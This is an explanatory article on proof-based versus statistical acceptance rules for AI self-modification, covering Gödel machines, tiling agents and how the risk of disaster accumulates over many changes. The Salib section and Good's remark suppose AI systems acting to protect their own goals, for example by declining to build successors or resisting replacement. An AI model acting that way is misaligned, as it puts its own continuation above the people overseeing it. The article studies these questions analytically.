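# Deductive and probabilistic standards for self-modification in AI systems

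## What has to be decided when an AI system changes itself

Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to its own program, parameters or goals. The term also covers building another system that then replaces it. A change can be as small as a patch to one function, or it can leave nothing of the old system in place. Every change needs an acceptance rule, which is the procedure for deciding whether it goes ahead. Under a deductive standard, the rule accepts a change only when a proof from axioms establishes a stated claim about it. A probabilistic standard allows evidence that leaves some chance of error, such as a score on a set of test tasks.

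### Proposing a change and accepting it

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes how self-modification usually works in current AI agents, which are programs built on language models that write code and call software tools. The agent proposes an update to itself, which may be a code patch, a rewritten prompt or a new set of trained parameters. An automated check, such as a test suite or a second model acting as reviewer, then accepts or rejects the update.

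The version now running is the incumbent, and the proposed version is the candidate. If the acceptance rule accepts the candidate, it runs next as the successor and becomes the incumbent for the next round. The proposer can use any method, including guesswork. A better acceptance rule does not improve the proposals. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) concede this limit for their own scheme in *Statistical Gödel Machines*.

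An acceptance rule can make a false acceptance, by accepting a candidate that does not improve the system, or miss an improvement, by rejecting one that does. A rule can avoid the first error by rejecting every candidate, or the second by accepting every candidate, so *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) tracks both the probability of accepting an unsafe change and the probability of accepting a good one at every step. Definitions of a false acceptance vary. Wu and colleagues include changes that have no effect, while *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) counts only updates that cause an unacceptable loss of performance, so error rates from the two works are not directly comparable.

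No rule avoids both errors in every possible case, as Moser and colleagues prove. Suppose an acceptance rule always halts with an answer, and call a program good if it outputs 1 and bad if it outputs 0. The incumbent outputs 0. A candidate can contain a copy of the rule, run it on the candidate's own code, and then output 0 if the rule accepts and 1 if the rule rejects. (A standard theorem of computability guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.) The rule therefore either accepts a program no better than the incumbent or rejects a better one. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which established that no program can decide every interesting question about what other programs do. The result concerns all possible programs. If a designer limits how long each candidate may run and how many candidates there are, an exact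 check becomes possible, but only for the score within those limits. Outside them, someone has to choose which of the two errors to tolerate.

### What can change

A candidate may differ from the incumbent in any of several parts. One is the ordinary code that feeds inputs to the model, calls tools and stores results. Another is the model itself, which consists of trained parameters, often billions of numbers. A candidate may also change the learning procedure that determines future parameters, the representation of the system's goal (which may be a reward function, a scoring script or a written instruction), or the acceptance rule itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that rewrites itself only on proof, and the design allows changes to all of these parts, including the axioms and the utility function that expresses the goal.

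A system's parameters are easily confused with its learning procedure. Wu and colleagues give the example of a system that lowers its learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters), trains from its current state, and ends up with a more accurate network. A test on new examples can justify installing that network, but evidence that the lower learning rate produces better networks in general has to come from many fresh training runs.

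A fault in the surrounding code or in the parameters usually has a chance of being detected later, because it lowers the score that the next check measures. A fault in the goal representation or the acceptance rule may go undetected, because later checks depend on those parts. Suppose a system should maximise the number of problems it solves, but an update to its scoring script mistakenly counts a timeout as a solution. The next candidate gives up sooner, scores higher and is accepted. A candidate that repairs the script will then record fewer "solutions" than the incumbent, and the rule will reject it. An update that damages the acceptance rule causes much the same problem, since any repair must then pass the damaged rule.

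In his 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky singled out code that affects how goals are represented or interpreted as unsuitable for statistical testing, because small risks there can add up over many changes. Wu and colleagues place the evaluator, the test data and the accounts of accumulated risk in a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite. The system in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) likewise cannot edit its own acceptance criteria. Systems restricted in this way cannot improve every part of themselves. Schmidhuber allows the goal to change but requires a proof that the new goal is better according to the old one.

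Self-modification is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader argued that any agent that takes in information modifies itself all the time. Another pointed to the pocket calculator, whose memory changes while its rules of operation stay fixed. For an acceptance rule, the practical question is whether a candidate can still be turned down at some point.

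### What a proof is

A formal system has axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and inference rules for deriving new statements from earlier ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements in the list by a rule. Checking a proof takes no insight, so a machine can do it.

Arithmetic provides a small example. Write 0 for zero and S(x) for the number after x, so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Take two axioms, which hold for all x and y:

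- x + 0 = x
- x + S(y) = S(x + y)

Add the rule that equals may replace equals. The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 then has three lines:

1. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0), from the axiom for x + S(y)
2. S(0) + 0 = S(0), from the axiom for x + 0
3. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)), by putting line 2 into line 1

A formal system is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Soundness is the stronger property. Adding the axiom S(S(0)) = 0, which means 2 = 0, makes the system unsound, because 2 is not 0 among the ordinary numbers. The system is still consistent, because all three of its axioms hold on a clock face with only two hours. If we also add the axiom that the number after any number is never 0, the system proves both that 2 is 0 and that 2 is not 0, and in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

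An acceptance rule that relies on proof can fail if its axioms are defective. If an axiom misdescribes the hardware, the rule can accept a harmful modification on a valid proof. If the axioms contradict each other, a proof exists for any modification. Even with sound axioms, the rule can miss improvements. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system of the usual kind, if it is rich enough for arithmetic, cannot prove some true statements. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must therefore ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove.

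### Expected utility and statistical evidence

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of a choice is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Suppose the incumbent always finishes a job in 4 seconds, while a candidate takes 2 seconds nine times in ten and 12 seconds otherwise. The candidate's expected time is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 seconds, so it is better if utility falls in proportion to time. If the designer cares about the worst case, the incumbent is better. The designer has to decide which of these counts as an improvement before the acceptance rule can apply either a deductive or a probabilistic standard.

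Often nobody knows the probabilities. Statistical methods estimate them from a sample, and any sample can mislead by chance. More observations make a misleading result less likely but don't rule it out.

### The standard of acceptance and the subject of the claim

"Deductive" and "probabilistic" describe how a rule comes to accept a change, not what the claim is about. Proof can be used in an uncertain world because claims about probabilities can be proved like any others. For example, if we take as an axiom that a six-sided die is fair, we can prove that the expected value of a roll is 3.5.

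Schmidhuber answered this objection by adding the axioms of probability and axioms about the environment to his machine's formal system, and by defining utility as an expected value. Under one of his sample theorems, for every environment the axioms allow, if the machine is in a certain state, then at some moment within the next 15,597 steps a particular input will appear with probability above 0.998. The theorem would still be correct if the input failed to appear. Wu and colleagues, who prefer statistical tests to proofs, agree that formal reasoning is compatible with random environments, but think it is difficult in practice to get an adequate model and a proof for a complex learning system.

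A probabilistic standard can also be mistaken for a deductive one, because the mathematics behind a statistical test includes proofs. A theorem may show that a test accepts a useless candidate at most 5% of the time, provided the sample meets stated conditions. But the theorem is about the test, and each candidate that passes is still accepted on evidence that could be misleading, so the standard is probabilistic.

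### Two candidate changes

In Example A, a system replaces its list-sorting code with faster code that must return the same output as the old code.

To prove A acceptable, someone first writes a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. Here, the specification is that for every list, the new routine halts and returns exactly what the old one returns. Proving only that the new code sorts correctly would not be enough. Suppose the routine sorts people by surname and two of them are called Khan. The old code leaves the two in their original order and the new code swaps them. Both outputs are correctly sorted, but some other part of the system may depend on the order.

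The proof covers every list, including lists nobody will ever try. Speed has to be proved separately, from axioms about how long the hardware takes to run each instruction, or else measured. Schmidhuber's machine would only have to prove which option is better, not calculate the exact benefit. He suggests that this may be easy when a change doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no resources to install.

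Testing A means running both routines on a sample of lists and comparing the results. If 3,000 randomly drawn lists produce no mismatch, we can be 95% confident that the routines disagree on fewer than about one in a thousand lists drawn the same way. But there are about 10^96 possible lists of ten 32-bit numbers alone, so a sample can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible lists, and it may miss a fault that appears only on very long ones.

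In **Example B**, a system trains its neural network further, and the retrained version scores better than the current one on a sample of tasks.

The test record is enough to prove that the modified system scored better than the original on a sample of tasks. But the claim of interest is that it will do better on the tasks it meets in use, and proving that requires axioms about where those tasks come from and an argument about how billions of parameters respond to them. For most tasks, such as answering questions in ordinary language, there is also no agreed specification of a right answer.

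Testing B is simpler. Suppose the system freezes the candidate and gives both networks the same 1,000 newly drawn tasks. The candidate alone solves 90 of them, the incumbent alone solves 60, and the two do equally well or badly on the other 850. Those 850 ties provide no information about which network is better. For the remaining 150, a simple test that Wu and colleagues also use calculates the probability that a fair coin would come up heads at least 90 times in 150 tosses, which is a little under 1%. A candidate no better than the incumbent would therefore rarely do this well, and a rule that tolerates a 5% error on this test would accept B. (This is not the same as a 99% probability that B is better, which would also depend on how plausible an improvement was beforehand.) The calculation fails if the tasks were already in B's training data, or if the system tried many candidates on the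 same tasks and kept the one with the best score.

### A short history

Software that improves itself "has been a dream of computer scientists since the inception of the field" (Yampolskiy, 2015). The British statistician I. J. Good proposed an early and influential version of the idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He suggested teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Because a selfish machine might not want to be replaced, he also suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

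*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Good added the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He did not give a rule for how one machine should judge the next.

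In the 1990s, the computer scientist Schmidhuber tried an empirical rule. His group's "success-story algorithm" let a learning system change itself and later undid any changes that had not been followed by faster gains in reward. His 2003 paper replaced this empirical test with a requirement for proof.

Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász met at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, from 11 to 18 November 2012 to work on how a system can reason about its own reasoning (MIRI, 2013). At that workshop and a larger one in April 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked on "tiling" agents, which approve successors that share their decision rule and goal. In *Vingean Reflection*, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares (2015) described the aim as getting an agent to reason reliably about its own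 future versions.

These MIRI researchers mostly began with agents that had to prove their actions acceptable, and ran into a theorem of logic that limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport instead considered agents that maximise expected utility, and sketched conditions under which such agents keep their properties over time. In October 2025, Wu and colleagues released the first version of their proposal to replace Schmidhuber's proof requirement with a statistical test.

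## Choosing a standard: how small risks add up over many changes

How strict an acceptance rule has to be depends partly on how often the system will use it. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster may be tolerable for a single change, but if the system takes that chance a million times, a disaster will probably happen. Yudkowsky used this reasoning to argue that a self-modifying AI may need proof, or something close to it, for its most dangerous changes.

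### The case for proof

Yudkowsky gave the argument in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, and the discussion around it supplied some steps that the post left implicit. Put together, the premises are:

1. A self-modifying AI may make a very large number of changes, perhaps a billion, each built on the one before.
2. If a change damages the goal, or the code that judges later changes, the system may never repair the fault.
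3. Testing leaves each change with its own independent chance of disaster.
4. A proof is as reliable as its axioms. If every proof uses the same axioms, the system runs the risk of false axioms once and not at every change.
5. A computer chip behaves predictably enough for proofs about programs to apply to it.

The conclusion is that tests are the wrong standard for changes that could cause a disaster. Yudkowsky thought only that something like mathematical reasoning might suit "certain particular types of self-modification during some developmental stages", and he did not promise absolute safety. According to a comment in the same thread, proof was "an obvious entry point", and the eventual solution might not use theorems at all.

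Fallenstein made much the same argument in a 2013 MIRI interview, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, and distinguished more sharply between kinds of change. An AI might rely on experience when it changes its image-processing code, because it can recover from a mistake there. Fallenstein did not expect it to rely on experience when changing the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the goal.

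### The arithmetic

Suppose each change has a probability p of causing a disaster, and a clean record so far does not alter the risk of the next change. All n changes then go well with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^n

When n × p is small, the answer is very close to n × p. Some results:

| Risk per change | 1,000 changes | 1 million changes | 1 billion changes |
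|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.000001% | 0.001% | 1% |

Keeping the total risk to 1% over a billion changes therefore requires a risk of about 1 in 10^11 per change. Fallenstein gave MIRI the same figure as sufficient for a 99% chance of success over "billions" of rewrites. That is correct for one billion rewrites, but over ten billion the total risk would be nearly 10%.

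Under the proof standard, let q be the probability that the axioms are false in a way that allows a disaster. If proofs carry no other risk, the total risk never exceeds q, however many changes the system makes. Suppose q is 1% and a good test leaves a risk of one in a million per change. Testing then has the lower total risk up to about 10,000 changes, after which proof is safer. On these numbers, a designer who expects a few hundred changes has no reason to demand proof.

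The figure for q is harder to defend than the figure for p. Engineers can estimate a test's failure rate by running it many times, but they have no such series of trials for a system that uses one set of axioms throughout.

The count n should include only changes that could cause an irreparable disaster. A system that retrains its network every night and edits its goal code once a year makes 3,650 changes to the network in a decade and 10 to the goal code. If a bad night's training does no lasting harm, only the goal code edits count, and n is 10.

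### How many changes a system would make

Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed Fallenstein for MIRI, argued that people hardly modify themselves at all, so the fact that they revise their beliefs and habits without proofs doesn't show that careful reasoning is enough. His own move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism greatly changed how he weighed evidence, but as far as anyone knows, his brain kept the same core learning algorithms. He added that people's goals do change quite often.

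Fallenstein put a harder case to Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, who doubted the need for proof. Suppose someone makes a whole-brain emulation of Steinhardt, a computer simulation detailed enough to think as he does. The emulation tries to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping Steinhardt's values, and it relies on careful but imperfect human reasoning. Fallenstein expected that the emulation would either fail, by losing those values or ceasing to work, or calculate how much confidence each change needed, realise that ordinary reasoning could not provide it, and not make the changes. Formally verified proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach that confidence.

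Steinhardt replied that this did not capture their disagreement. He objected that the argument was very abstract, and said his own work on AI and program verification had led him to the opposite view. He argued that an AI could choose modifications that are easy to reason about, for instance by dividing the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and checking the transitions between them.

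As the emulation example shows, an agent can choose to make fewer than a billion changes. If it stops after 1,000, each with a risk of one in 100,000, it runs a total risk of about 1% without proving anything, but it gives up every later improvement.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives a different reason to expect fewer changes. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a more capable successor would threaten the system it replaces for the same reasons that more capable AI threatens people. The usual argument for expecting many changes is that a capable system would keep improving itself, because more capability makes almost any goal easier to reach.

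A system might try to remove the threat by giving its successor the same objective. Salib answers that training can leave a system with a goal that differs from its official objective. In his example, an AI is trained to make paper clips but comes to value bending metal. It then trains a successor on the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient, and comes to value casting. It improves on the official objective but fails at the original AI's goal of bending metal. The original AI can't copy its real goal to the successor either, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

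Such mismatches occur in practice. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI learned to open chests with keys in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When the experimenters moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key, although half were useless.

According to Salib, what a system does depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a more capable successor, and aligning that successor with its own goals. In three of the six possible orders, alignment comes before recognition of the danger, and the system improves itself without ever pausing. In the other three, it holds off or stops partway until it can align its successors. Salib thinks the most likely order is recognition, then self-improvement, then alignment, because each seems to require the skills of the one before and more.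 He therefore predicts that, "at least if AIs have their way", progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability.

If Salib is right, n stays small during the pause, so small risks have little chance to add up. But the pause ends once the system can align its successors, and it must then decide how certain to be about each one, which is the question Yudkowsky started from. Salib's argument also leaves out much of current practice, because he sets aside tool-like systems that people use to improve AI. When developers run a coding agent in a loop of patches and tests, for example, they decide how many changes it makes. Salib himself warns that people may push capabilities to superhuman levels. His evidence about AI comes from models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, which could explain the risk arguments when asked, but this is weak evidence that a system would turn down an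 upgrade because of those risks.

### Whether later versions repair earlier faults

Even before the tiling post, a commenter objected to the claim that some faults last forever. In a discussion of *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post about the Singularity Institute (as MIRI was then called), the commenter argued that nobody can assume a bug will survive a billion modifications unnoticed. The fourth or tenth generation of the design might fix it, and people and machines might solve the problem together.

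Someone replied that this overlooks where the bug might be. A bug in the code that decides on modifications may cause the system to mislabel bugs and then add new ones instead of removing the old one. The objector answered that he was claiming only that a small risk at each step need not make failure nearly certain, not that success was inevitable.

Another participant asked what would bring a faulty system back towards success. If success means becoming an effective agent of some kind, a selection process might correct errors because ineffective versions are outcompeted. But no such pressure favours one goal over another. A system may well learn what its designers intended, but it can learn this as a fact, like the mass of the Moon, without changing what it pursues.

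That reply holds for the goal and for the acceptance rule, but it is much weaker for ordinary code. It also assumes that nobody outside the system checks it. People who can inspect the running version and restore an old one do not depend on the system's damaged judgment.

Over a billion changes, repair greatly reduces the total risk only if it catches nearly every fault. If each change has a one-in-a-million risk of causing disaster, and repair catches 99% of the faults before they do lasting harm, the effective risk per change falls to one in 100 million. A billion changes still lead to disaster with a probability above 99.99%. To bring the total risk down to 1%, repair would have to catch 99.999% of the faults. Over 10,000 changes, catching 99% of them reduces the total risk from about 1% to 0.01%.

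### Whether each change carries its own risk

The formula above gives every change the same risk. In the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a reader pointed out that risks might shrink instead. If the probabilities of disaster at successive changes are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, they add up to about 1.1%, even over infinitely many changes.

Another commenter asked what would make the risks fall. Help from outside might do it, but he found neither the amount of help nor the time needed for it plausible, and thought it absurd to claim to know both well enough to calculate with. The AI's own growing computing power is another candidate, as a participant in the earlier discussion noted, but a system could equally well settle for a fixed risk of one in 10^10 per change to save resources. (He thought that would doom us all. Over a billion changes it comes to about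 10%.)

Testing is unlikely to produce such a series. The 3,000 clean trials in Example A could only show that the failure rate was below about one in a thousand, and lowering that bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials. The series requires a risk of one in 10^11 by the tenth change, which would take 300 billion clean trials to show. A slower decline does not help much, because however a designer divides a total risk of 1% among a billion changes, the average share is one in 10^11.

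Failures may also be connected. A commenter in the earlier discussion argued that they cannot be independent, since either the design has a flaw that spoils some fraction of changes or it does not. If so, a series of changes without failures is evidence that there is no flaw. Suppose we think it 50% likely that the acceptance rule has a flaw that ruins one change in ten. After ten changes known to have gone well, that probability falls to about 26%. As the commenter also recognized, if the flaw would ruin only one change in a million, ten good changes barely change the probability.

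When failures share a single cause, the total risk can't exceed the probability that the cause is present. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a flaw that gives each change a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and there is no other source of failure. The risk over a million changes is then half of 63%, or about 32%, and it can never exceed 50% however many changes are made. A false axiom is likewise a single fault that can cause many bad decisions. Testing and proof therefore differ here only in degree, because tests also rest on shared assumptions. Yudkowsky's argument depends on each test also adding a new risk.

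Steinhardt wanted to use this kind of connection deliberately. He said that the first tool he would reach for was a martingale, which is a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. Fallenstein worked out what this could mean. Let X be a number between 0 and 1 that measures the quality of the system, where 0 means a failure it can never recover from. The system accepts a change only if the expected value of X afterwards is at least as high as X now. (Strictly, this makes X a submartingale.) Then:

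- Since X is never above 1, the probability that X is above 0 at any later time is at least the expected value of X at that time.
- The expected value of X at that time is at least the present value of X.
- So the probability that the system has avoided failure is at least the present value of X.

A system that starts at X = 0.99 therefore has at least a 99% chance of surviving any number of changes, even though each change may carry some risk.

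Fallenstein thought this described the goal without showing how to reach it. Steinhardt replied that a new description can suggest methods, such as a system taking a risk only when it expects to learn enough from it to reduce later risks. Another commenter asked where the guarantee for each step would come from, since test results stop applying when circumstances change. Someone answered that not all statistical tests assume unchanging circumstances. Fallenstein later told MIRI that martingales allow slightly larger risks now and then but still require extreme confidence at most steps. This follows mathematically, because a system at 0.99 has at most 1% of risk left for all its future changes together. A designer could use the method as an error budget but would still need separate evidence that a particular change is safe.

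A commenter claimed that many statistical methods can put the probability of a failure at no more than 10^−100. The reply was that this normally takes about 10^100 examples, except in special mathematical situations. Some tests for prime numbers are an exception. Each independent trial has at least a 50% chance of exposing a number that is not prime, so such a number has less than a 1 in 10^11 chance of passing 37 trials. No comparable test exists for whether a new goal representation will lead to disaster.

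The commenter also correctly noted that a modest number of samples can show, with extremely high confidence, that two averages differ by no more than 0.01. About 1.2 million independent tasks are enough to estimate an average score between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, with an error probability of 10^−100. But a system can have an excellent average score and still fail disastrously in one case out of a billion.

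Both examples also assume that the tests resemble later use. Fallenstein considered this the main obstacle, because what matters about an early rewrite is how the AI will behave once it is superintelligent and has spread through the solar system, and nobody can simulate that without already having those resources. The commenter objected that a problem with no structure for statistics to exploit would have none for a proof to use either. Whoever writes the axioms also has to make true claims about circumstances nobody has yet seen.

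### What remains at risk under proof

Yudkowsky's claim about chips applies to the early period, when the system changes only code inside a computer. Even then the hardware can fail, for example when a cosmic ray strikes a transistor. Fallenstein's answer to MIRI was to prove how a program would behave on an ideal computer, then use error correction and probabilistic reasoning to show that a real computer will very probably behave the same way. If three computers check each proof and each computer errs independently one time in a million, a majority will be wrong about three times in 10^12. Over a billion changes, the total risk from these errors is about 0.3%.

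Independence is easier to defend for errors caused by cosmic rays than for mistakes in design, because three copies of a faulty proof checker all make the same error. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan* argued that people introduce compromises and errors when they build a provably safe design, so the finished system is not itself provably safe. The post concluded that such a design needs the same safety protections as one built on rules of thumb.

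Even on a predictable chip, a proof can establish what a program will output but needs further axioms to establish how those outputs will affect people or markets. Fallenstein accepted this and expected an AI to use logic to reason about its own components and other methods to reason about things like chairs. This limitation matters little for the faster sorting routine in Example A but a great deal for the retrained network in Example B.

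The changes share the single risk q only while the axioms stay the same. A system that moves to new hardware or begins to act in a new environment needs new axioms to describe that hardware or environment. If each set of axioms has an independent 1% chance of being dangerously wrong, the chance that at least one of a hundred sets is dangerously wrong is back to about 63%.

Requiring proof has drawbacks. Muehlhauser objected that formal verification scales badly, because it takes a great deal of computation and many hours of human work to specify what a complicated system should do. Fallenstein expected future AIs to manage it, partly because designers could give them intuitions about code that translate easily into formal proofs. The requirement also slows development, and it does little good if a less careful system overtakes the safe one. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan* warned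 that developers who ignore the requirement would probably finish first.

### Whether the model applies to real AI

Jonah Sinick doubted that any of this would be relevant to the AI that people eventually build. In the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he offered two other models of a self-improving system: the Chinese economy, and a chess program that adjusts how it values positions according to which settings win more games. He saw no reason to think that agents reasoning in formal logic were a better guide than these, or than any of perhaps 10^10 other models.

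Sinick expected the first general AI to consist of many interacting specialised modules, like a human mind, and not to have a mathematically defined utility function. He also expected its builders to develop it by experiment, as the first bridge builders did. They faced trillions of possible combinations of materials and shapes, but finding that one material was too weak ruled out every design that used it. He thought safety research without such feedback risked resembling advice on raising children from a psychologist who had never met a child.

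Yudkowsky answered doubts of this kind by comparing the problem to chess. With unlimited computing power, a program could play perfect chess by working through every possible continuation. Someone who cannot describe that program does not understand the rules of chess or the structure of the problem, and has no hope of building a player with limited computing power. Describing it is still a long way from building Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world champion in 1997. He argued that, similarly, someone who cannot say how an idealised agent should approve its successors is far from building a stable self-modifying AI. He admitted he could not be certain the two cases were alike.

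In reply to Sinick's alternatives, Yudkowsky said he would welcome a paper on how one economy could build another while every price still derived from the same set of basic values, which would be another way to approach the same problem. He also rejected the image of 10^10 separate models, since ideas in computer science carry over from one program to the next. A machine-learning student whom Sinick had probably consulted also joined the discussion. He doubted that an AI would need to prove its modifications safe, or could, but thought it reasonable for researchers with different intuitions to pursue different programmes.

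The chess comparison is a good defence of studying idealised agents, but it gives weaker support to the claim that real systems should demand proof, because a perfect method for an unlimited machine may have no workable version for a limited one. The arithmetic applies however the AI reasons, whether it is a neural network, a modular mind or a logical agent, as long as changes are numerous and their failures are independent and irreversible. Sinick's doubt is about whether proof would be available as the remedy. If the part of a system that represents its goal is a trained network, there is no short piece of goal code whose preservation could be proved.

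## Requiring a proof before each change: the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must find a proof before it rewrites any part of itself, whether the change is a faster subroutine or a new goal. He published the design ten years before Yudkowsky argued that small risks add up, and he required proof for a different reason. He wanted a general problem solver that could improve every part of itself without human help, and he thought testing would often take too long.

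A machine designed to maximize its total reward over a single lifetime could fully test only one program, because measuring a program's lifetime reward takes the whole lifetime. A proof can predict the result of such a test, and a machine can check a finished proof quickly.

### The solver and the proof searcher

The initial software has two parts that share the computer's time. The solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning program, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for pairs made up of a replacement program, called switchprog, and a proof that running it would be useful. If switchprog runs, it may overwrite the solver, the searcher, the axioms and everything else except a few parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

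The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, which build a proof line by line using a small set of special instructions. One instruction adds an axiom, and another applies an inference rule to earlier lines. A third reads part of the machine's memory and adds what it finds as a theorem, since running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its output. It does not read values that would change during the reading. Only these three instructions can add a line, so every line is an axiom, a recorded observation or a valid inference.

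A proof technique can change the machine's software only by calling an instruction named check(), which works as follows:

1. It looks at the last line of the proof. If that line is not a "target theorem", which says that running switchprog at a stated time t₁ would be useful, check() stops.
2. It also stops if too little time is left before t₁.
3. Otherwise it sets a variable called switchbit from 0 to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and hands control to switchprog.

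In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber says that any ordinary computer can become a Gödel machine by loading this kind of software. The resulting machine can't compute anything that other computers can't.

### The axioms

The searcher starts with six kinds of axiom:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory. One might say that the counter for the current instruction goes up by 1 unless there is a jump.
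- Reward axioms give the cost of computation and the value of inputs. For example, total reward might rise by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- Environment axioms limit how the world can respond to what the machine does. They may allow any computable probability distribution, or they may make the world completely predictable.
- Standard axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of symbols.
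- Initial state axioms record the starting contents of memory, including the searcher's own code.
- Utility axioms define the goal.

The software therefore contains a full description of itself. Schmidhuber points out that this is not circular, because a program can include a routine that prints the whole program.

In the standard version, utility is the expected total reward from the present step until the end of the machine's life:

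u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at step t, and T is the last step. E_μ is the average over the environment's possible responses, weighted by their probabilities under a distribution μ. The axioms may be the machine's only information about μ. A designer can choose a different utility function, such as the worst-case reward.

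### The target theorem

The target theorem states that at time t₁, running switchprog has higher utility than carrying on with the present software. In symbols:

u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ]

Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >. The machine then changes itself as soon as it proves that the change will not make things worse. Wu and colleagues count accepting a change with no effect as a false acceptance, so the relaxed rule can lead to false acceptances even when every proof is correct.

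The right-hand side of the inequality includes everything the present software would go on to do, including searching for better replacements. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. It has found candidate A, which takes 10 steps to install and then earns 2 per step. If the machine waits, its searcher will find candidate B after 100 more steps. B also takes 10 steps to install, and then earns 3 per step.

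| Choice | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Install A and stop searching | 990 × 2 = 1,980 |
| Keep the present software and install B later | 100 × 1 + 890 × 3 = 2,770 |
| Install A, keep searching at the same speed, install B later | 100 × 2 + 880 × 3 = 2,840 |

The version of A that keeps the proof searcher satisfies the target theorem, but a version that deletes the searcher fails it, even though that version would double the machine's income.

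The time t₁ matters because a change that is useful now can be useless later. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that leaving immediately is no worse than continuing to think. The rewrite can be limited to making the agent leave the house and decide the route on the way. Schmidhuber expects such limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones.

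### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's main result is that any change the machine makes is "globally optimal". By this he means that running the present switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one later. The proof is short:

1. The target theorem compares running switchprog with continuing to search.
2. Continuing to search includes every replacement that the searcher would find and install later, so the utility of continuing already takes them into account.
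3. If waiting for one of those replacements were at least as good as switching now, the target theorem would be false.
4. Assuming the axioms are consistent, the machine could not then have proved it.

A proved change is guaranteed to be better only if the system is sound, at least for target theorems. Consistency is not enough, because a consistent system can still prove a false target theorem, for instance from an axiom that understates how long the hardware takes to copy a block of memory.

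"Globally optimal" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because the theorem compares a change only with what the present searcher would do if it kept running. In the example above, if the searcher would never find B, waiting is worth only 1,000 units. The machine would be right to install the version of A that stops searching, even though B exists and earns more.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever change itself, because it covers only the changes the machine does make. Schmidhuber accepts that one can construct environments and utility functions for which no target theorem is provable, and that a real machine will also miss improvements whose proofs are too long for its time and memory. He adds that people can't do much either if no proof exists, but that is true only of people who also insist on proof. An engineer who can't prove that a change is useful may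 still try it and measure what happens.

### How the machine searches for proofs

A simple way to search is to generate every possible proof in order of length, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Searching through proof techniques can be much faster, because a short program can write a long proof. Schmidhuber's Method 5.1 gives each technique running time in proportion to a probability chosen in advance. If there are K possible instructions, a technique w that is l instructions long can have the probability

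P(w) = K^(−l)

The search runs in phases. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique w whose probability P(w) is at least 2^(−i), gives it at most 2^i × P(w) steps, and then erases its temporary results. A technique with probability 1/8 first runs in phase 3, for at most one step. It gets up to two steps in phase 4 and up to four in phase 5.

Schmidhuber proves that this method has the best possible order of complexity. If some technique w needs f(k) steps to produce a proof for a problem of difficulty k, the search needs at most a constant times f(k) steps. The constant is roughly 1/P(w) and does not depend on k. It can be enormous, although computer scientists often ignore constants when they compare methods.

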